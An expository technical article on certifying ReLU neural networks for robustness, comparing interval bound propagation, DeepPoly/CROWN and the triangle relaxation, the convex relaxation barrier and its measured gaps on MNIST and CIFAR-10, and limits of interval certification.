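# Limits of convex relaxations and interval bounds in certifying neural networks

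## Certifiers, relaxations and exact bounds

A neural network certifier is an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs over a set of inputs. Its main use is to prove robustness, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer under every small change to an image. Finding the true minimum and maximum of a network's output takes a lot of computation. Certifiers that scale to large networks therefore bound a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and usually many that it cannot. Researchers call this a convex relaxation when the larger set is convex. The crudest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a single interval for each neuron.

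Bounds from a larger set are safe, so any property proved with them is true, but they are also loose and leave some true properties unproved. Since about 2019, a small number of theoretical papers have studied how much of this looseness can be avoided through a better relaxation, a different network for the same task, or training.

### What a robustness proof has to show

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with ReLU activations. An affine layer maps a vector v to Wv + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. The activation function ReLU(v) = max(0, v) then replaces each negative coordinate with zero. Fixing the sign of every ReLU's input reduces the network to a single affine function. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces.

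A classifier network outputs one score per class and assigns the label with the highest score. A robustness specification takes one input x₀, usually a test image, and a radius ε, and requires the same label for every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. These inputs form a box, a set in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval.

Testing cannot settle whether the label holds on the whole box. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that an image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing even two values per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images. A directed search does far better than enumeration but can still miss bad inputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten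 eight whose label did not change under a gradient-based attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius, 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that changed the label to two.

The margin for each wrong class is the correct class's score minus that class's score. The network predicts the correct class throughout the box if all of these margins stay positive there. A margin is a linear combination of scores, so one can fold it into the last layer to get a network with one output. A certifier then computes a lower bound on that output over the box, and a positive bound proves that the margin stays positive there.

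The folding also tightens the bound, as Gowal and colleagues show, because bounding the scores separately discards what they have in common. Suppose the two scores are h + 1 and h, with h anywhere in [0, 2]. The separate intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], which allow a margin as low as −1. After folding, the margin is the constant 1. Researchers usually report a network's certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust at that radius.

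### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exactness

A certifier is sound if it never proves a false property, so its bounds always enclose the true range. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds exact bounds, equal to the true minimum and maximum. In terms of errors, a sound verifier misses no violations but may raise false alarms, while a complete one raises no false alarms (Meng, Bai et al., 2022, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*). The three methods defined below, IBP, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, are all sound but incomplete.

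When an incomplete certifier fails to prove a property, the property may be true or false. Suppose the true minimum of a margin over an input box is 0.3 and the certifier returns a lower bound of −0.2. The network is robust on that box, but the bound doesn't prove it. The certifier could have returned the same bound if the true minimum were −0.1, in which case the network would not be robust. Telling the two cases apart requires either a tighter bound or an input in the box that the network gets wrong. The bound does not have to be exact, since a lower bound of 0.05 would have proved robustness in the first case.

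Exact verification of ReLU networks is coNP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. A certifier that is fast on every network must therefore give something up, and since an unsound proof is worth little, what designers give up is exactness. (Papers that call the problem NP-complete usually mean its mirror image, the search for an input that breaks the property.)

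Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that the hardness holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region that contains an open set. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness problems, including classification robustness, are coNP-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem in coNP but no harder.

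In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that the bad cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights that a little noise would destroy. The proof starts from a worst-case network with weights between −1 and 1 and adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias. At a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every such network, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for all problems in NP. These are all worst-case statements. Typical trained networks may well be easier, and Soltanalian does not claim otherwise.

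Reluplex (2017) is an early complete verifier that solves linear arithmetic problems extended with ReLU constraints. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of a single example for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Later complete methods scale further. Many of them use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each case with a relaxation, so fast incomplete bounds are useful for exact verification too.

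The soundness proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so an implementation may not be sound. Singh and colleagues built their certifier to be sound under floating-point rounding, and they list Reluplex among the earlier tools that were not.

### Three ways to bound a ReLU

IBP, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation differ mostly in how they treat unstable ReLU neurons. Suppose earlier computations place a ReLU's input v in the interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the output is v, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable over the region, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph has a kink inside the interval, so no single linear equation fits it.

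Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only one interval per neuron. If the input intervals of an affine layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output intervals have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. A ReLU maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole computation takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes through the network.

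Given a box of inputs, each IBP step computes exact bounds for each neuron taken alone. IBP loses precision between steps because it passes the next layer a box that allows every combination of values within those bounds. The neurons share inputs, so many of these combinations can never occur.

DeepPoly, the certifier of Singh and colleagues, keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons. It is mathematically identical to a method called CROWN, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. For an unstable neuron the two bounds are

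λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower bound can be either 0 or v, and DeepPoly picks whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines, which is 0 when u ≤ −l and v otherwise. Keeping both lower bounds would be tighter, but the number of constraints could then explode over many layers.

To bound a later neuron, the algorithm substitutes these linear bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the input coordinates remain. For an upper bound, it substitutes a neuron's upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line where it is negative. The maximum of the resulting linear function over a box is easy to compute.

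In a fragment of the example network from Singh and colleagues, the substitution gives a tighter bound than IBP. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both ReLUs have inputs in [−2, 2], so IBP bounds the sum by 2 + 2 = 4. The DeepPoly upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2 because x₂ cancels. Since x₁ is at most 1, the DeepPoly bound is 3, compared with a true maximum of 2.

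A single linear lower bound can also be looser than an interval bound. For a ReLU whose input v ranges over [−1, 2], the area rule selects v as the lower line, which gives the neuron a lower bound of −1. IBP gives a lower bound of 0, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

The triangle relaxation keeps both lower bounds. It goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and for an unstable neuron on [l, u] it consists of three inequalities:

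- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ v
- output ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

They enclose a triangle in the input-output plane, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on the interval, the smallest convex set containing it. No convex relaxation that relates a ReLU's output only to its own scalar input can be tighter.

The certifier collects the inequalities for all neurons, adds the affine layers as equations, and passes everything to a linear programming solver, which minimises or maximises the output. Ehlers takes the initial values of l and u from interval arithmetic, then tightens them by solving linear programs for individual neurons, and can repeat the process with the tighter triangles.

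Tightening l and u makes the relaxation more precise because the triangle shrinks with the interval. At v = 0, where the true output is 0, the relaxation permits any output up to −lu/(u − l). This limit is 0.5 for an input range of [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10]. Loose bounds in early layers therefore produce looser triangles in later layers.

DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation represent an affine layer by an exact equation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) observe in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the usual relaxations do this, except for IBP.

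### The maximum of two numbers

The smallest example on which all three methods fall short has one ReLU. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y), because the ReLU adds x − y when x is larger and 0 otherwise. Let x and y both range over [0, 1]. The output's true range is then also [0, 1]. The ReLU's input v = x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the neuron is unstable.

IBP bounds ReLU(v) and y each by [0, 1] and adds the intervals to get [0, 2]. An output of 2 is impossible because it would require y = 1 in the first term and y = 0 inside the ReLU. IBP still includes it because replacing the ReLU's output with an interval discards the fact that both terms contain the same y.

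DeepPoly replaces the ReLU from above by (v + 1)/2. Substituting v = x − y gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is largest at x = y = 1, where it equals 1.5. From below, the choice λ = 0 leaves the bound y and the choice λ = 1 leaves the bound x. Both have minimum 0 on the square. DeepPoly's range is therefore [0, 1.5].

For the triangle, Baader and colleagues compute the same upper bound of 3/2, at the same corner. The two lower inequalities together tighten the relaxation by forcing the output to be at least max(x, y), which is the function itself. The minimum of max(x, y) is still 0, so the range stays [0, 1.5].

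The substitution removes half of the excess in the IBP bound because it keeps track of y inside v. The rest comes from the relaxation of the ReLU itself. At x = y = 1, the ReLU's input and true output are both 0, but the triangle permits an output of 0.5. The triangle contains the point (0, 0.5) because it is the midpoint of two corners, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which correspond to the inputs x = 0, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 0. The average of these inputs is x = y = 0.5, where the extra 0.5 from the ReLU is harmless because the total is only 1.

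The triangle relaxation constrains the ReLU's output only through the difference x − y, which is 0 along the whole diagonal of the square, so it permits the same ReLU outputs at (1, 1), where y already contributes 1, as at (0.5, 0.5). The relaxation therefore loses the link between x − y and y. Restoring that link requires a constraint on the ReLU's output that involves x and y jointly, as in multi-neuron relaxations, which treat several neurons or inputs together.

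The network's output never exceeds 1.2 on this square, but none of the three certifiers can prove it.

### Exact on one region, exact on every box

These bounds are looser on some boxes than on others. If x ranges over [0.6, 1] and y over [0, 0.5], then x − y is at least 0.1, so the neuron is stable. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation then reduce the network to y + (x − y) = x and return the exact bounds, [0.6, 1]. IBP returns [0.1, 1.5] because it still adds separate intervals for y and x − y, so the y's don't cancel.

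A network can also have exact bounds on a large region and loose ones inside it. Take the network for the maximum and clip its output at 1:

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)).

On the unit square the maximum never exceeds 1, so the clip changes nothing and the network still computes max(x, y). IBP bounds the inner sum by [0, 2], the argument of the outer ReLU by [−1, 1], and both the outer ReLU and the final output by [0, 1]. This output range is exact, and the triangle relaxation gives it too. If both inputs are restricted to [0, 0.5], the true range is [0, 0.5], but IBP returns [0, 1] and the triangle relaxation returns [0, 0.75]. The clip gives exact bounds on the unit square only because it was placed using prior knowledge of the maximum there.

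Exactness on one chosen region is thus easy to achieve, and theorists have mostly required more. Baader and colleagues say that a network encodes a function if it computes that function at every input in the domain, and they call a relaxation precise for the network if its bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box inside the domain. This standard is demanding but natural for robustness, where each test image and radius defines its own box.

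### Four questions about looseness

Many networks can encode the same function, and the same certifier can give them very different bounds. On the domain [0, 1], the networks ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) both compute x, but IBP bounds the first by [0, 1] and the second by [−1, 2]. Asking whether a certifier is precise enough can therefore mean several different things, depending on what one holds fixed.

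1. How loose is a certifier on a given network? Both are fixed, and one compares the certifier's bound with the exact answer or, where that is too expensive, with the best attack anyone can find. Salman and colleagues do this for trained image classifiers.
2. Does some network encode a given function so that the certifier's bounds are exact on every box? Here the function and the certifier are fixed and the network is free.
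3. Does some network come within a small error? For a tolerance δ > 0 chosen in advance, the computed bounds must lie within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. The network only has to approximate the function, and it may grow as δ shrinks.
4. Does training find such a network? A construction on paper may need far too many neurons, or weights that gradient descent would never reach. In the other direction, Gowal and colleagues found that IBP is often loose on arbitrary networks but that training against the IBP bound can make the network adapt until the bound is tight.

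The answers only partly constrain each other. An exact encoding also answers the small-error question, but small error does not guarantee an exact encoding, since the error might shrink towards zero over a sequence of ever larger networks without reaching zero for any of them. A classifier needs neither kind of precision everywhere, because its certified accuracy depends only on whether the lower bounds on its margins are positive on the boxes around the data. A loose bound on one network, however large, also leaves open whether a different encoding would do better. For example, the 1.5 computed above applies to y + ReLU(x − y) and does not rule out a deeper, less obvious network for the maximum on which the triangle relaxation returns exactly 1.

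## The best bound any single-neuron relaxation can give

IBP, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation belong to a family of certifiers that constrain each ReLU's output only through that ReLU's own scalar input. In 2019 Salman and colleagues put this family into one optimisation framework and proved that no member can give a tighter bound than the family's tightest relaxation, including some methods that look quite different. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier, and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute it for real image classifiers and compare it with the classifiers' actual robustness.

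### Verification as an optimisation problem

Take a ReLU network with n hidden layers. Write a₀ for the input, vₖ for the vector of ReLU inputs in layer k and aₖ₊₁ for the vector of ReLU outputs, with k running from 0 to n − 1. Once a margin is part of the last layer, its smallest value on a box is the solution of this problem:

minimise c·aₙ + c₀, subject to

- a₀ lies in the input box
- vₖ = Wₖaₖ + bₖ for every layer
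- aₖ₊₁ = ReLU(vₖ) for every layer
- lₖ ≤ vₖ ≤ uₖ for every layer

The last condition is redundant in the exact problem as long as the bounds lₖ and uₖ are valid, but the relaxations need it. Everything here is linear except the ReLU equations, which make the problem non-convex.

The framework replaces each ReLU equation with the inequalities g(vₖ) ≤ aₖ₊₁ ≤ h(vₖ), where g is convex, h is concave, and the ReLU lies between them on the interval from lₖ to uₖ. The relaxed problem minimises the same objective over a larger set, so its minimum is a sound lower bound on the margin.

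The tightest possible g is the largest convex function that never exceeds the activation, and the tightest h is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. Salman and colleagues call the result the optimal layer-wise relaxation. For a ReLU this is the triangle, so the problem becomes a linear program. The framework also covers smooth activations such as tanh, whose optimal relaxation is bounded by straight segments and pieces of the curve.

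"Optimal" here refers to one activation at a time. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull, so relaxing the whole network to its convex hull would give exact bounds. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding that hull is no easier than exact verification. Taking the hull of each neuron separately is easy but gives a larger set. For the network y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, the true maximum is 1, while the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1.5.

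A certifier can compute the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons as Ehlers does, by solving the same relaxed problem for one neuron at a time. The full procedure, which Salman and colleagues call LP-ALL, goes through the network layer by layer, solving a minimisation and a maximisation for each hidden neuron, and then solves a linear program for each wrong class.

No certifier in the framework can give a tighter bound than LP-ALL. In the first hidden layer, each ReLU input is an affine function over a box, so its interval is exact. In every later layer, LP-ALL's intervals are at least as narrow as any other certifier's, and the triangle on a narrower interval lies inside the triangle on a wider one.

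### Where the known certifiers fit

Many fast certifiers keep only one lower and one upper line for each unstable ReLU. They all use the triangle's upper line. For the lower line they use αv with some slope α between 0 and 1, which is valid because ReLU(v) ≥ αv for all such α. They differ in how they set the slope:

- Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify, three certifiers from 2018, use α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.
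- CROWN and DeepPoly use 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area.
- Wong and Kolter's method, also from 2018, allows any α. It starts from the dual problem, explained below, but Salman and colleagues show that it gives the same numbers as Fast-Lin or CROWN when it uses their slopes.

When one line bounds each activation from above and one from below, back-substitution gives the bound without a linear programming solver. Salman and colleagues call this solving the problem greedily, because each substitution involves only the neuron being replaced. IBP is the case that takes the least computation. It substitutes back through a single layer, turns the result into a box and repeats the process from that box.

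A fixed rule for choosing the slope sometimes gives a loose bound. For v in [−1, 1], the function ReLU(v) − v/2 equals |v|/2, so its minimum is 0. CROWN uses a slope of 0 or 1, which bounds the function below by −v/2 or v/2, and either one gives a bound of −0.5. Fast-Lin uses a slope of 1/2, which gives the exact bound of 0. For ReLU(v) alone, the slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, while the slope 1/2 gives −0.5. In practice, CROWN and DeepPoly usually do better than Fast-Lin and DeepZ.

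The triangle gives 0 for both functions because it keeps both lower inequalities, output ≥ 0 and output ≥ v. Averaging the two with weights 1 − α and α gives output ≥ αv, so the triangle implies every sloped lower line.

### Why the dual view gives the same limit

A second group of methods used Lagrangian duality for verification. These methods drop a constraint and add a term to the objective: the amount by which a candidate solution violates the constraint, times a multiplier. This term is zero wherever the constraint holds, so optimising the new objective without the constraint gives a valid bound for any multiplier. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the best bound.

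Wong and Kolter take the dual of the relaxed problem. A dual can give a weaker bound than the problem it comes from, but Theorem 4.1 of Salman and colleagues shows that the optimal value of this one equals the relaxed minimum. The theorem requires only that g and h have bounded slope. The usual textbook condition for such a result, that some point satisfies every inequality strictly, can fail here. For instance, if a neuron's input is always −1 but the computed interval is [−1, 1], the triangle allows only the output 0, so no point satisfies its inequalities strictly. The proof instead shows that a small change to the constraints can lower the optimum by at most a proportional amount.

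In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed taking the dual of the original non-convex problem, with the true ReLU rather than a looser relaxation of it. According to Theorem 4.2, this dual has the same value as the dual of the optimal layer-wise relaxation, so keeping the true ReLU doesn't improve the bound.

The network y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square shows what happens. To bound its output from above, treat v as a separate variable in [−1, 1] and attach a price μ to the constraint v = x − y. The new objective is

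y + ReLU(v) + μ(x − y − v).

Its maximum over all x, y and v, now chosen independently, is an upper bound for every μ. It splits into two parts:

- the maximum of μx + (1 − μ)y over x and y
- the maximum of ReLU(v) − μv over v

For μ between 0 and 1, the first part has a maximum of 1, at x = y = 1. The maximum of the second part is the larger of μ, at v = −1, and 1 − μ, at v = 1. The sum is smallest at μ = 1/2, where it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and values of μ outside [0, 1] give larger bounds. The triangle relaxation also gives 1.5, even though this calculation uses the true ReLU throughout.

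The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Once Lagrange multipliers replace the constraints linking the neurons, each neuron's problem is to optimise a linear function of its input and output over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same optimum on the graph as on the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle. Decoupling the neurons therefore introduces the triangle relaxation, even in a method that never states it explicitly.

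Corollary 4.3 combines the two theorems to show that the best relaxed bound equals the value of the original problem's dual for activations such as ReLU, step, sigmoid, tanh and polynomials, and for max pooling with disjoint windows. The general condition is that no two outputs of an activation layer share an input to that layer.

These results prove that a large class of methods shares one limit, but not how far that limit lies from the true minimum. The distance is zero on a box where every neuron is stable, and 0.5 in the example above. Salman and colleagues had to measure it for trained classifiers.

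### The measured gap in robust error

The experiments compare three algorithms. LP-ALL computes the limit. LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's method throughout. LP-LAST takes its intervals for the hidden neurons from LP-GREEDY and solves only the final linear programs exactly.

LP-ALL is far too slow for ordinary use. A network with 10,000 neurons needs an estimated 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which would take about eleven days on one processor at ten seconds each. The experiments ran some 100 million programs in total on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

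To measure how loose the LP-ALL bound is, the study compared it with results from two other methods. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient of the loss to search the box for a misclassified input. The other was an exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). It gives each unstable ReLU a switch s that must be 0 or 1, and adds the inequalities output ≤ us and output ≤ v − l(1 − s) to the triangle's two lower ones. If s may take any value from 0 to 1, eliminating it leaves exactly the triangle, a reduction that *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) also describes. MILP and LP-ALL therefore differ in whether s must be a whole number and, in practice, in where their intervals come from.

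The first experiment concerned the robust error on MNIST, the share of test images for which the network misclassifies some point in the box. The certified accuracy is 100% minus a certifier's upper bound on the robust error. MILP had one hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, the true robust error is known only to within a range.

MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two layers of 100. The prefixes give the training method: NOR for ordinary training, ADV for training on PGD attacks, and LPD for training against Wong and Kolter's relaxed bound. These are some of the results of Salman and colleagues:

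| Network | ε | Test error | LP-GREEDY, at most | LP-ALL, at most | True robust error (MILP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 2.05% | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 2.05% | 99.39% | 97.95% | 53.37–94.04% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 1.53% | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 3.33% | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 4.18% | 67.50% | 60.14% | 14.36–30.81% |
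| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 4.09% | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 39.22% | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% |

For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the best single-neuron relaxation, LP-ALL, proves only that the robust error is at most 61.59%, although the true value is at most 34.37%. So for at least 27 of every 100 test images, the network is robust but LP-ALL can't prove it. This number could be as high as 45, since MILP didn't finish on every image. Going from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL tightens the bound by just under 10 points, but it takes enormously more computation and most of the gap to the true value remains.

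ADV-MLP-A has a single hidden layer, so the interval for each ReLU's input is exact. The entire gap between 30.81% and 60.14% therefore comes from replacing ReLUs with triangles, not from loose intermediate bounds.

The row for ordinary training at ε = 0.05 is much less informative. MILP could prove very little there, so LP-ALL's bound may be anywhere from 4 to 45 points too high.

### Why some networks show a small gap

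For the networks trained against the relaxation, MILP finished within the hour and found the exact robust error. For LPD-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the exact error is 14.45%, compared with 17.24% from LP-ALL. At ε = 0.3, the two differ by about a third of a percentage point.

This is because the training loss uses the relaxed bound on the margin, which equals the true minimum margin minus the looseness of the relaxation. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the relaxation is tighter. One way to tighten it is to make neurons stable on the boxes around the training images, since a stable neuron adds no looseness. The speed of MILP is consistent with this explanation, because a stable neuron needs no binary variable.

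At ε = 0.3, the network loses ordinary accuracy, misclassifying 39.22% of unperturbed test images. The loss is much smaller at ε = 0.1, where its test error is less than a point above that of ADV-MLP-B. Its robust error there is 14.45%, below the lowest value possible for ADV-MLP-B, 16.25%. Salman and colleagues therefore say that the barrier need not hold back training methods, a question covered in the later discussion of training for certifiability.

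### The measured gap in certified radius

The second experiment fixed the image and varied the radius. For each image there is a largest radius ε at which the network still gives the right answer on the whole box. An attack that succeeds at some radius gives an upper bound on this value, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The search for both bounds covered MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used mostly convolutional networks. LP-ALL took so much computation that the experiment used only ten images from each dataset.

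On MNIST, the radius that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for LPD networks. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all models. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.0150 with LP-GREEDY, 0.0163 with LP-LAST and 0.0189 with LP-ALL, while PGD's average was 0.0527. The best relaxation, LP-ALL, thus closed about a tenth of the gap between LP-GREEDY and PGD.

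These ratios overstate the looseness by an unknown amount, because a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller radius. The search was also coarse, stopping at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius for the two algorithms that need more computation. For several networks, the radius for both is exactly 5% above LP-GREEDY's. An error of that size matters when comparing the three algorithms but is too small to explain a factor of 1.5, let alone 5. The figures for individual networks are also rough, because there were only ten images per dataset.

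Training against the relaxation helped less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For the small convolutional network, the median gap between LP-ALL and PGD was 43% of PGD's radius with LPD training, about the same as with ordinary training (44%) and much wider than with adversarial training (25%). The LPD network's average certified radius was 0.078, about two and a half times the radius of 8/255 used in training. The gap may have stayed wide because the training does not reward tight bounds at radii that large, but Salman and colleagues do not test this explanation.

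In untrained networks with random weights, PGD's average radius was roughly 2 to 4.5 times the certified one. The gap therefore exists before training, and ordinary training does little to close it.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues measured the triangle relaxation again in 2020, with linear programs for the hidden neurons as in LP-ALL. They took the first 1,000 test images, dropped the misclassified ones and counted how many they could verify. As an upper limit they used the number of images on which a gradient attack with many random restarts had failed. The following three networks show how much the gap varies:

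- On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons and no adversarial training, the triangle relaxation verified 201 images at ε = 0.026, out of at most 842. DeepPoly verified 160.
- On a convolutional MNIST network trained with DiffAI, another method that trains against relaxed bounds, it verified 743 images at ε = 0.3, out of at most 831.
- On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks, it verified 373 images at ε = 2/255, out of at most 482.

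Some images that survived the attack may not be robust, so the limits of 842, 831 and 482 are probably somewhat too high. That error could hardly account for a shortfall of more than 600 images on the first network. As in the earlier results, the gap is wide after ordinary training and narrow after training against a relaxation.

Both sets of measurements used small networks and are now six or seven years old. More recent work mostly assumes the barrier holds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (May 2026) still describes it as an inherent limit on single-neuron methods and tries to overcome it by adding joint constraints for a few selected neurons, but does not measure the gap again.

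### Three sources of looseness

Salman and colleagues name three places where the relaxation loses precision.

**Neurons of the same layer.** The relaxation treats the inputs of a layer's ReLUs as if they filled a box. The earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², has a true maximum of 2. Each ReLU input ranges over [−2, 2], but the pair always lies in the diamond where the two absolute values add up to at most 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both inputs are 1, and each triangle permits an output of 1.5, so the bound is 3. Relaxing both ReLUs together over the diamond would give 2. The linear program includes the dependence of both neurons on x₁ and x₂, but it has no constraint that links the two outputs to the shape of the diamond.

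**Recursion through the layers.** Besides widening later triangles, loose early bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose a network computes max(x, y) on the unit square as before and passes max(x, y) − 1.2 to another ReLU. Its true input never exceeds −0.2, so it always outputs 0. The triangle relaxation allows max(x, y) to reach 1.5, so the ReLU's computed input and output can both be as high as 0.3. Salman and colleagues expect this effect to be worst in very deep networks and in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer many times.

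Every unstable ReLU adds some looseness, and a single neuron can add a lot. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that for any number of inputs, there is a neuron and a point in its input box where the triangle permits a higher output than a relaxation over all the inputs jointly would. This gap grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. Splitting the problem at v = 0 removes the looseness at that neuron because the ReLU is linear in each half.

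A method can get past the barrier by improving on any of these. Several already do, and the framework excludes them:

- semidefinite relaxations, which use quadratic constraints to relate neurons within a layer
- relaxations that treat an affine layer and the following ReLUs together
- exact verifiers, and hybrids that combine relaxations with case splitting
- methods that bound how fast the network's output can change with its input

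Randomised smoothing is also outside this framework. It certifies a classifier that averages over random noise, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. Methods outside the framework are not always tighter. The semidefinite relaxation is sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation and sometimes looser, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also call their tighter relaxation "single-neuron" because it handles one ReLU at a time. The barrier does not apply to it, because it constrains the ReLU's output through all of the neuron's inputs jointly rather than only through their weighted sum.

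### Optimised slopes and the same limit

Some later certifiers outperform "the LP", but this doesn't necessarily mean they have broken the barrier. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps CROWN's two lines per neuron but optimises the slopes α by gradient steps on a GPU, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so stopping the optimisation early can make the bound looser but not unsound.

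In the example ReLU(v) − v/2 on [−1, 1], a search over α would move it from 0 or 1 towards 1/2, raising the lower bound from −0.5 to the exact minimum of 0. In general, the slopes act as variables in the dual of the linear program. Xu and colleagues note that the best slopes therefore give the same bound as the linear program if both start from the same intervals for the hidden neurons.

α-CROWN can nevertheless beat a linear program in practice, since it can also use the slopes to tighten those intervals. The linear programs in such comparisons usually take their intervals from a cheap method and leave them fixed, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain. In the terms of Salman and colleagues, the opponent is a version of LP-LAST.

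α-CROWN can't give a tighter bound than LP-ALL. Each interval it computes for a hidden neuron comes from lines that the triangle already implies, so the interval can't be narrower than the one from LP-ALL. By the argument about nested triangles, the output bound can't be tighter either. However, α-CROWN can approach the limit faster, since bound propagation runs in parallel on GPUs and linear programming solvers largely don't.

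Wang and colleagues extend the method to β-CROWN, which adds parameters for the constraints created when a verifier splits a neuron into its positive and negative cases. Without splits, β-CROWN has the same limit as α-CROWN. With splits, it can pass the barrier because the split ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

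## A three-point problem that interval bounds cannot fully certify

Salman and colleagues measured gaps for particular trained networks, and another network for the same task might have tighter bounds. In *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) proved that changing the network doesn't always help with IBP. They found a dataset of three points on a line that a very small network classifies robustly, although IBP cannot fully certify any ReLU network on it. A 2021 preprint of the paper also contains a theorem about networks with one hidden layer.

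### Where IBP loses precision

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, because at most one of the two ReLUs is positive at any input. Its true minimum on the box [−r, r] is 1 − r, reached at both ends. IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, r] and subtracts both upper limits, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r. The output is positive on the whole box for every r below 1, but IBP proves this only for r below 1/2.

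The output could be 1 − 2r only if x were both r and −r. IBP allows this for the same reason that it allowed an output of 2 for max(x, y) on the unit square. When a variable occurs several times in a formula, interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as a separate variable, which is called the dependency problem.

Linear bounds avoid the problem in this example. The upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. They add up to r because x cancels, so DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both give the exact lower bound, 1 − r.

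*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that IBP can also be loose in a network without any ReLUs, because of the wrapping effect. An affine layer can tilt a box, and IBP then encloses the tilted shape in a larger upright box. For example, applying the layer that maps (x, y) to (x + y, x − y) twice gives (2x, 2y), so on [−1, 1]² each final coordinate ranges over [−2, 2]. For each coordinate, IBP gives the exact range [−2, 2] after the first layer but [−4, 4] after the second.

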